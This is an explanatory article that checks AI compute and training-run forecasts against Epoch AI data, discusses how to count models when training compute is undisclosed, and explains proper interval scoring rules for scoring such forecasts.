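Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first worldwide total to compare with the forecast, reporting that computing capacity had passed 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January 2026. The total left out most of the final quarter's sales because Nvidia's latest reported quarter had ended on 26 October, so the forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025 was not necessarily an overestimate.

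In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Chips take time to install, so fewer were running. With a delay of one quarter, about 16 million H100e would have been running at year-end, and with a delay of two quarters, about 12 million. The forecast of 18 million was 10% too low, 12% too high or 50% too high, depending on which figure a scorer uses.

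Sales are the fairest comparison because Dean calculated the stock of chips from shipments. He also subtracted old chips, which Epoch AI doesn't do. Without that subtraction, his production figures add up to 20 million H100e, the same as the measured total.

The two sources also define an H100-equivalent differently. Dean uses total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Epoch AI compares only the speed of 8-bit operations. Most chips run twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits, so the two measures usually agree. A chip that ran 8-bit operations no faster than 16-bit ones would count as twice as many H100-equivalents under Dean's definition as under Epoch AI's.

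Another difference is that Dean leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of the H100's performance. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table, these chips add up to about 0.9 million H100e, mostly from Google's TPU v5e, Nvidia's H20 and Amazon's first Trainium. That is around 5% of the total, too little to change the comparison much.

The age of the chips matters more. Dean counts 2 million H100e from before 2023, while Epoch AI counts only about 0.3 million in its data, which start in 2022 and at first cover only Nvidia and Google. Chips sold from 2023 onwards are easier to compare.

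| H100e | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2023 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Sold in 2024 | 5 million | 5.3 million |
| Sold in 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million |
| Total for the three years | 18 million | Just under 20 million |

In the right-hand column, the 2023 and 2024 figures are sums from the January table, and the 2025 figure is the rest of the 20 million. These are also estimates, and Epoch AI has revised them. According to its *Changelog*, it raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36% in January 2026 and cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March.

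On this comparison, the forecast for 2025 was about 15% too low, apparently because manufacturing difficulty slowed production less than Dean allowed for. Average packaging capacity in 2025 was roughly twice the 2024 average, and doubling packaging with 1.35 times the efficiency would give growth of 2.7 times. Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in new capacity that year is also 2.7 times, although the agreement between such rough figures could be partly luck.

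### Growth in sales and growth in stock

Epoch AI's first estimate of the growth rate was 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. The forecast of 2.25 is far below that interval, but it is mainly a rate for the world's stock from 2025 to 2027, while Epoch AI fitted its rate to quarterly sales since 2022.

The stock of chips is the running total of sales. Its growth rate depends on how many old chips it contains, until it settles at the growth rate of sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Dean expected it to grow by a factor of 2.1, partly because his starting stock included many chips from before 2023.

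His production figures match sales better. They grow 2.2 to 2.4 times a year from 2025 to 2027, close to the 2.5 times a year since 2024 that Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100, at roughly sixfold. The earlier estimate of 3.3 combined that surge with the slower growth that followed.

The newer rate of 2.5 is also below the old 90% interval. That interval covered only uncertainty about the average past trend, assuming the trend was constant, and was not a prediction interval for later years. An older Epoch AI estimate, covering only Nvidia's chips, put growth in the stock at 2.3 times a year since 2019, close to the rate Dean chose.

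The forecast of 40 million H100e for the end of 2026 is probably too low. If sales grow 2.5 times from about 13 million, they will add around 33 million during the year and bring the total to 53 million. The total would reach only 40 million if sales grew about 1.5 times. Shipments of Google's chips have been growing much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, up from the January table's figure of about 0.8 million for the same quarter of 2025.

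Spending is also ahead of the forecast. Dean expected spending on AI data centres to be $600 billion in 2026, while Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026.

The forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 could still be close. Going from 53 million to 100 million would take sales of about 47 million in 2027, only 1.4 times those of 2026. If growth slows, a forecast that was too low in earlier years can still be right in the final year, so a scorer who checked only the final year would miss the earlier error.

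Measured growth also depends on the unit. By Epoch AI's measure of how well chips run AI agents, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running a trained model often depends more on moving data in and out of memory than on calculation. Dean switched to memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI agents a company could run.

### The leading company's share

OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of the data centres it uses, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Dean's figures imply about 1.6 million, or 9% of 18 million. His growth forecast was too low, but he offset this by starting from 460,000 at the end of 2024, a little above Epoch AI's later estimate of 400,000.

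OpenAI's share is harder to estimate. It is 8.5% of the 20 million H100e sold, 11% of the 16 million that may have been running, or 14% if only 12 million were running. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and counting the chips it uses for this could raise OpenAI's total by about 25%.

It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had the most chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives it a narrow lead in the median estimates, but Google DeepMind could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100e. A forecast about "the leading company" is a forecast of the largest value among several companies, so it can be correct even if the forecaster names the wrong company.

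Dean forecast that the leading company would have around 10 gigawatts of power capacity by December 2027. OpenAI's plans for that year are at least as ambitious. According to Epoch AI, it expects its data centres to reach a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

The leader's share cannot keep growing at this pace. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow 33% faster than the total. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry. Anyone extending the rate of 3.4 times a year into the 2030s would have to lower it towards the growth rate of the world's total computing power.

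### The largest training run

Dean forecast the size of training runs from the same figures. In the scenario, the leading company trains a series of fictional models. The run from July 2025 to February 2026 shows how he got from chips to FLOP:

1. The world has 18 million H100e. The company has 9% of them and uses 40% of its share for training, which comes to about 650,000 H100e.
2. Each H100e can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 30% of that peak, they sustain about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP per second together.
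3. Eight months is about 2.1 × 10^7 seconds, so the run takes about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Training period | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| October 2024 to May 2025 | 10^27 |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 |
| April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 |

Two more rounds of training later in 2027 add 10^28 FLOP each. From the first run in the table to the third, training compute grows 20-fold in 22 months, or about fivefold a year. That roughly continues the historical trend, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives as four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

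In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the model with the largest known training run, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is half the size of the run forecast for May 2025 and an eighth of the one forecast for February 2026. Leading developers now publish little about training compute, so the largest actual run may be bigger.

Developers had enough chips for larger runs. The largest data centre had about 300,000 H100e in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, it could have completed a 10^27 FLOP run. By July 2026, the largest known site had about 700,000 H100e, enough for 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP on the same assumptions. If OpenAI was using 40% of its chips for training at the end of 2025, it also had enough to supply the 650,000 H100e in the worked example.

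A single model is less likely to have received all that training. The calculation counts all the computing the company uses for training over eight months as one run, including the later stages in which a model attempts tasks and gets feedback. But companies also train smaller models and abandon some runs. Dean calls his breakdown of how a company uses its chips a best guess.

The median case in Epoch AI's 2025 scenarios for model counts starts from the 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP calculated earlier and grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, which gives about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP for February 2026 and 8 × 10^27 for March 2027. Both figures are about 40% of those in the forecast for AI 2027, mostly because Epoch AI assumed training runs of a little over three months, while the AI 2027 forecast assumed eight to twelve.

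### Limits later in the decade

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. They calculated a separate range for each of four constraints.

| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
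| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (delays in moving data during training) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. As with chip components, the tightest constraint limits the size of the largest run, so the upper end of the range for data is irrelevant if power runs out first.

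Dean's path would pass that central figure well before 2030. Growing fourfold a year from 2 × 10^28 FLOP in March 2027, the largest training run would reach about 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP three years later, which is still within the ranges for power and chips. But Dean expects chip production to slow after 2027, which makes it doubtful that this growth would continue.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supply forecast from 2026, also predicts a slowdown. It projects about 370 gigawatts of AI computing capacity worldwide by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026, with yearly growth falling from around 2.2 times to 1.25 times. It identifies the main limit as the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

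As a check, Europe 2031 assumes the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031, enough to produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI capacity between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. If half of their output went to AI chips, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, just above the forecast. But AI chips accounted for only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. Adding 340 gigawatts would take around 40% of the machines' output on average over the period, so other buyers would have to give up a large part of their supply.

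Europe 2031 drew heavily on the AI Futures Project's figures and adjusted them downwards, so its forecast is not independent evidence for the earlier one. Its growth rates are in gigawatts, which rise more slowly than H100e as chips become more efficient. The choice of unit also affects national shares. China has about 11% of the world's AI computing capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because its domestically made chips use more power for the same work.

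## Finding the true number when developers do not publish it

The outcome of a forecast can remain unknown after its date passes, because leading developers now publish less about how they train their models. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025. Only one training compute figure, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of the others, or inferred that it must be above the threshold. It also found 22 models that were probably below the threshold but that it could not rule out.

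### Three ways of estimating training compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can count the operations. A model's size is its number of parameters, the learned numbers inside it. The training data of a language model consists of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives the usual formula for language models:

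Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these only the active parameters count.

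Other developers disclose their hardware instead. Training compute is then chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × training time, the same calculation forecasters use for the largest training run. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. At 30% of the peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, and at 50% the total would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because that avoids guessing this share.

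When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores:

1. Collect the scores of models with known training compute on several benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the score to training compute.
3. Find where the undisclosed model's score falls on each curve, and read off the training compute.
4. Take the median of the results.

To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known training compute and estimated their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

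Errors of that size can lead a scorer to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its benchmark scores implied 1.5 × 10^25. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, the benchmark-based estimate for the 70-billion-parameter version was 2.0 × 10^25, about three times the true 6.3 × 10^24.

Benchmark estimates also tend to be too high for newer models, because better training methods get higher scores from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, or to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute when they answer.

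Eight of the 33 models have no figure. Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough hardware to train models on that scale. The total therefore depends on how much uncertainty a scorer will accept.

| Models counted | Number at or above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Only those with "high-precision" estimates | 9 |
| Those with "high-precision" or "low-precision" estimates | 23 |
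| All with a numerical estimate, including "speculative" ones | 25 |
| The full list | 33 |
| The full list and the 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out | 55 |

A few models only narrowly make the list. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which works out to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the list's threshold. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2 had used that much and performed worse than Inflection-2.5.

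### The latest counts and what they include

In late November 2026, the total on Epoch AI's page was still 33. The newest models on the page date from about mid-2025, so the total is out of date as a count of the world's models. The page covers publicly disclosed models and leaves out fine-tuned versions of those already listed.

Only two of the 33 models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, would be a third, at an estimated 5 × 10^26.

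Estimates of the cumulative count can fall even though the true count can't. Kumar and Manning cited two models above 10^26 in April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so their count must have included a different model that the later list doesn't put above 10^26.

Counts also depend on which models qualify. In May 2025, Epoch AI put at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a training compute estimate. A forecast of 150 would have been nearly right if the scorer counted notable models, far too low if the scorer counted all models, and far too high if the scorer counted only notable models with an estimate.

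A question about the number of new "frontier models" needs to specify a definition, because Epoch AI has published two. Its *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines them as models that were in the top 10 by training compute when they came out, while the description on its main database page uses the top 5.

Post-trained models, which developers make by training an existing model further, raise a similar problem. Epoch AI counts o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the three would count as one in a forecast of new training runs, and the total would fall from 33 to 31. Likewise, Grok 4 would not add to the count above 10^26 if xAI made it by training Grok-3 further.

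Some models never become public. A company could train a model above a threshold and use it only internally, so that the model never appears in the data. Other models are publicly known but not released. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch AI put it on the list, so a count of released models would have excluded it.

Data on new models arrive late. Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release but adds others only periodically. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data used to fit their forecast because they expected that year's records to be incomplete. A count taken the day after a forecast period ends will usually be too low, especially for thresholds far below the largest models.

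### Smuggled chips and undisclosed fleets

Chip totals have the same problem when owners hide how many they have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e to China by the end of 2025 in violation of US export controls, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines evidence from both ends of the smuggling route.

On the export side, indictments and news reports describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. If 100,000 chips in the known cases did reach China, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Epoch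 AI's final estimate has a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

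Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two distributions. The combined interval is narrower than either original because high draws from one are often averaged with low draws from the other. This narrowing is reasonable if the errors are independent, but the two sets of evidence share several smuggling cases. Treating the two estimates as equally likely to be right would instead give a range of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

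Uncertainty about smuggling makes little difference to a forecast of the world's chips, since sales figures already include chips that were later smuggled, but it matters a great deal to a forecast of China's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, so its total at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, was between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. Nobody could say whether a forecast of 2 million was too high or too low.

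Other evidence indicates large-scale smuggling but does not establish the amount. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Estimates of a single company's chips can be more precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a power-based estimate of about 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method 506,000. Dean's starting figure of 460,000 for that date was about 20% above the power-based estimate and 9% below the spending-based one.

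### Settling the rules in advance

A scorer can avoid some of these disputes by naming a source and a date before anyone makes a forecast. For a count of models above 10^26 FLOP, the rule could be to count the models in Epoch AI's downloadable table that have a release date up to 31 December 2026 and an estimate above the threshold. The scorer would also have to name the download date, because the table changes daily, and specify how to treat speculative estimates and models without a figure.

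The scoring date matters for chip forecasts too. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the total in its data on chip owners by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%. A forecast scored a day earlier would have been compared with the inflated total.

A forecasting question can include rules for handling revisions, as Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* does. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. If Epoch AI changes its method, the market uses the latest official scores at the end of the year. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, whoever settles the market can adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous.

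Another option is to wait, which gives a database time to catch up and sometimes allows new facts to come out. For example, investigators who catch a smuggler may uncover years of earlier shipments. But waiting does not help if a developer never discloses its training compute, and it delays the feedback that forecasters need to improve.

A scorer can also annul a question, so that it affects nobody's score. In February 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether the US government would deem that someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Forecasters put the probability at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report such models to the government.

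Annulling a question is fair when it no longer makes sense. But routinely annulling questions because data is missing would bias the record, since the remaining questions would mostly concern developers that publish their figures. A forecaster could then look accurate while being poor at predicting secretive developers.

### The same forecast as a hit and a miss

Kumar and Manning forecast with 90% probability that 3 to 11 models would be above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025. The table applies different counting rules to Grok 4 and the models on Epoch AI's list.

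| Models counted as above 10^26 FLOP | Count | Result for a forecast of 3 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3, with Grok 4 as a version of the same model | 1 | Miss (below) |
| Grok-3 and Grok 4 | 2 | Miss (below) |
| Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 | 3 | Hit |
| Those three and all eight models without a figure | 11 | Hit |
| Those eleven and one other model from late 2025 | 12 | Miss (above) |

Whether the forecast reaches its lower bound depends on whether Claude Opus 4 is above the threshold. Epoch AI's central estimate is above it, but Epoch AI says the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The threshold is exactly in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

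The upper bound counts all eight models without a figure as above 10^26, which few people would assume. But the list has no models from the second half of 2025, and each large one would raise every count in the table. A scorer who chose the rule after seeing these numbers could decide the result.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a public forecasting platform, faces the same difficulty with a question on whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The estimate for Grok 4, the largest known model, is half that amount. If that estimate is too low by a factor of two, Grok 4 has already reached the threshold, and Epoch AI allows for errors of up to a factor of three even in records it labels "Confident".

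### Averaging the score over plausible outcomes

A scorer can give each plausible count a probability, score the forecast against each count, and average the scores, weighted by probability. For the models in the table, a scorer might assume that Grok-3 and Grok 4 are separate models and certainly above 10^26, that Claude Opus 4 has a 50% chance of being above it, and that each of the eight models without a figure has a 10% chance, independently of the others.

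The count is then below 3 only if Claude Opus 4 and all eight are below the threshold, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9^8, or about 22%, so the forecast gets 78% of a hit. If the eight are either all above or all below the threshold, perhaps because the same assumption about hardware applies to all of them, the chance of a miss is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, and the forecast gets only 55% of a hit. The scorer has to state these assumptions, preferably before seeing the forecasts.

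*Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) justifies this kind of averaging mathematically. It starts from a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. If the scorer uses the right probabilities for the true value given the measurement, the averaged score has the same expected value as a score against the truth, so honest forecasting remains the best strategy.

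Scoring forecasts without allowing for measurement error can reward the wrong forecast. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that the true value will follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, and independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of 4. Measured values then have a standard deviation of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². If the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, is applied to measured values, the forecaster would do best by reporting 5 instead of an honest 3. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that noisy outcomes generally favour more spread-out forecasts.

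Naveau and Bessac build on an earlier correction by Ferro that requires only the size of the measurement error. In the bell-curve case, Ferro's correction subtracts the error's variance, here 16, from the squared distance between the forecast's centre and the measurement. Averaging also requires a view on how likely each true value was before the measurement, but Naveau and Bessac prove that its results vary no more from case to case than Ferro's, and often less.

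For AI forecasts, the hard part is finding those probabilities. Epoch AI's confidence labels offer a starting point because it treats them as 90% intervals, with "Likely" meaning within a factor of ten. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model with a "Likely" estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has about a 69% chance of being above 10^25. But as with the eight models in the example, a scorer also needs to know whether the errors are linked, and the labels don't show that.

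### Predicting the world or the database

Naming a source gives forecasters a reason to predict what the database will show instead of what is true. Epoch AI's list is an extreme case. Someone who guessed in mid-2025 that nobody would update the page could have forecast 33 models above 10^25 FLOP for November 2026 and been exactly right. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2026 was 51 to 119. Scored against the same page, their forecast would look much too high, even though developers have released many large models since mid-2025.

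Without a named source, each forecaster can defend a different count, and nobody can compare their scores. If everyone knows the source in advance, they all face the same gaps and errors, and the scores show who best predicted the source's number. This works only if that number stays close to the quantity people care about. A regularly updated database is a much better choice than a page that might not change for a year.

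The right count to score against also depends on what the forecaster set out to predict. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast covers only notable models, so its own dataset of them is the natural choice. But then one organisation supplies both the forecast and the outcome, and decisions such as rounding Inflection-2.5 up to the threshold can change a count. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to the same data but wanted to help governments plan for all the models above a threshold. They warned that their medians were probably too low for that purpose, so even if their forecast matches the database, a regulator could face more models than it had planned for.

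## Scoring a range with a lower and an upper bound

Once a scorer has settled on an outcome, the simplest way to judge a range is to check whether it contains that outcome. But this test favors the widest range, even if that range is useless to a regulator. A forecast that between zero and a million models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 is certain to be right, while Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38 could be wrong.

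Penalizing width helps only if the scorer balances the penalty correctly against the reward for a hit. Suppose a scorer adds one point for each model of width and subtracts 30 points for a hit, and forecasters want the lowest total. A forecaster whose beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 models would do best with a range that has about an 81% chance of a hit. With a standard deviation of 20, the forecaster's 90% range would be 66 models wide and score 39 points on average. A single number would score close to zero, so the forecaster would do better to give one, even though it would almost certainly miss.

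Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) call this Casella's paradox, after the statistician George Casella, in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. They warn that scores that trade off width against hits at a fixed rate typically lead to it.

A proper scoring rule avoids such problems. A forecaster's expected score for an answer is the average of its scores over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the forecaster assigns them. A scoring rule is proper if no answer has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

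Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* (Mitchell and Ferro) gives the example of scoring a rain forecast by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a distance of 0.42 if they say 30%, but only 0.30 if they say 0%. Under this score, forecasters do best by rounding their beliefs to 0% or 100%.

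### The interval score

The interval score is a proper scoring rule for prediction intervals. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and some people call it the Winkler score. For a range from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, and an outcome y, the score is:

| Outcome | Interval score |
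|---|---|
| Inside the range | u − l |
| Below the range | (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) |
| Above the range | (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u) |

Lower scores are better, as in scoringrules, a Python library for scoring forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front of the formula, so higher scores are better in their paper.

The Kumar and Manning range of 12 to 38 has a stated probability of 90%, so α is 0.1 and the multiplier 2/α is 20. If 24 models exceed the threshold, the outcome is inside the range and the score is the range's width, 38 − 12 = 26. If 45 models do, the outcome is 7 above the upper bound and the score is 26 + 20 × 7 = 166.

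Suppose a rival gave a 90% range of 18 to 30. With an outcome of 24, the rival scores 12 and beats Kumar and Manning by 14 points. With an outcome of 45, the rival scores 12 + 20 × 15 = 312 and loses by 146 points. These are the largest possible margins in each direction, so the rival risks losing far more than it could gain by giving a narrower range.

### Why honest bounds have the best expected score

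Let Y be the outcome, which the forecaster doesn't yet know. The expected score is:

(u − l) + (2/α) × E[max(l − Y, 0)] + (2/α) × E[max(Y − u, 0)]

where E is an average over the forecaster's beliefs. To find the best upper bound, consider raising u by a small amount h:

1. The range gets wider, which adds h to the score.
2. If the outcome is above u, the penalty falls by (2/α) × h. The forecaster believes that this has a probability of P(Y > u).
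3. The expected score therefore changes by h × [1 − (2/α) × P(Y > u)].

The change is negative, and so an improvement, as long as P(Y > u) is greater than α/2. The forecaster should therefore raise u until α/2 of the probability lies above it, which makes u the 1 − α/2 quantile. By the same argument, the lower bound l should be the α/2 quantile.

For a 90% range, raising the upper bound by one model always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 20 points if the outcome is higher. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of a higher outcome is above 5%. The penalty for each bound doesn't depend on the other bound, so a similar score can handle several quantiles at once.

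The multiplier has to match the stated probability. It is 4 for a 50% range, 10 for an 80% range, 20 for a 90% range and 200 for a 99% range. If a scorer used 20 for 80% ranges, forecasters would score best by giving their 90% ranges instead.

Scores for different stated probabilities aren't comparable either. A forecaster whose beliefs follow a bell curve expects a score of about 4.1 standard deviations for an honest 90% range and 3.5 for an honest 80% range. Someone who chose 80% would therefore appear to be a better forecaster than someone with the same knowledge who chose 90%.

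The proof concerns expected scores, so a worse range can easily score better on a single question. Suppose the true probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 25 models, with 5% below 12 and 5% above 38. The expected score is then about 33 for the range of 12 to 38 and 54 for the rival's 18 to 30. But the outcome has about a 55% chance of being between 18 and 30, where the rival always scores better, so a scorer needs many questions to tell which forecaster is better.

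### The same forecast on a logarithmic scale

A scorer can also take the logarithms of both bounds and the outcome before calculating the score. In base 10, the width of the range from 12 to 38 becomes log(38/12), or 0.50. An outcome of 24 scores 0.50. An outcome of 45 adds a penalty of 20 × log(45/38), or 1.47, for a total of 1.97.

| Outcome | 12 to 38, linear | 18 to 30, linear | 12 to 38, logarithmic | 18 to 30, logarithmic |
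|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 26 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 45 | 166 | 312 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| 5 | 166 | 272 | 8.10 | 11.35 |

Outcomes of 5 and 45 are both 7 models outside Kumar and Manning's range, so they have the same linear score. The logarithmic score uses ratios instead. The outcome of 45 is 1.2 times the upper bound, but the lower bound is 2.4 times the outcome of 5, so this score is four times worse for 5. It therefore penalizes expecting too many models more than expecting too few by the same number.

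The choice of scale can also change who wins. Suppose another rival gave a range of 30 to 60 and the outcome was 35. Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38 also contains 35, so only the widths matter. Kumar and Manning win on the linear scale, with a width of 26 against the rival's 30. The rival wins on the logarithmic scale, with a width of 0.30 against their 0.50, because 60 is twice 30 while 38 is more than three times 12.

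Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true quantiles, on both the original and the logarithmic scale. A forecaster who gives the outcome a 5% chance of exceeding 38 also gives its logarithm a 5% chance of exceeding the logarithm of 38. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) explains that the scorer can apply any increasing function to the bounds and the outcome, and the same two quantiles still give the best expected score.

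They also show that the ordinary, linear interval score is essentially the only one that counts misses above and below equally and stays the same when the bounds and the outcome all shift by the same amount. The logarithmic version lacks both properties, but its score doesn't depend on the unit of measurement.

Whether to score a range on a linear or a logarithmic scale depends on the use of the forecast. If an agency needs one more inspector for every few models, the effect of an error grows in proportion to the number of models the forecast missed by, so a linear score fits. For training compute or the world's chip stock, where errors in growth rates multiply, a logarithmic score makes more sense. The scorer should choose the scale before knowing the outcome, since the choice can determine which forecast wins.

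### Small counts and ranges of zero to zero

Kumar and Manning's 5% and 95% quantiles for the number of models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 are 0 and 5. A count can't be below zero, so the outcome can fall outside this range only by exceeding 5, which they gave a probability of at most 5%. Their "90%" range therefore contains at least 95% of the probability.

When outcomes are whole numbers, several ranges can also tie for the best expected score. Brehmer and Gneiting take a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The ranges 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all qualify as the 80% interval. They contain the outcome with probabilities from 80% to 100%, but all have an expected score of 3. The range from 1 to 2, for example, has a width of 1 and a 20% chance of a 10-point penalty. A scorer can ask forecasters to choose the narrowest of the four, but doing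 so doesn't improve their expected score.

Brehmer and Gneiting point out that this complicates tests of whether ranges contain the outcome as often as they should, because even a perfect forecaster's ranges can contain it too often. Comparing forecasters by their average interval scores is still valid.

In an extreme case, both bounds are 0. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance that any model will exceed some very high threshold. Raising the upper bound from 0 to 1 would add one point for width but reduce the average penalty for misses by at most 0.8 points, so the 90% range that reflects the forecaster's beliefs is 0 to 0. This range scores 0 if no model exceeds the threshold, 20 if one does and 60 if three do.

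Another forecaster might put the chance at one in a million and give the same range. If no model crosses the threshold, both get a perfect score, and the scorer can't tell whose probability was closer to the truth. Many questions like this would also lower both forecasters' average scores and make them look impressive. For such thresholds, asking for the probability that at least one model will cross is better.

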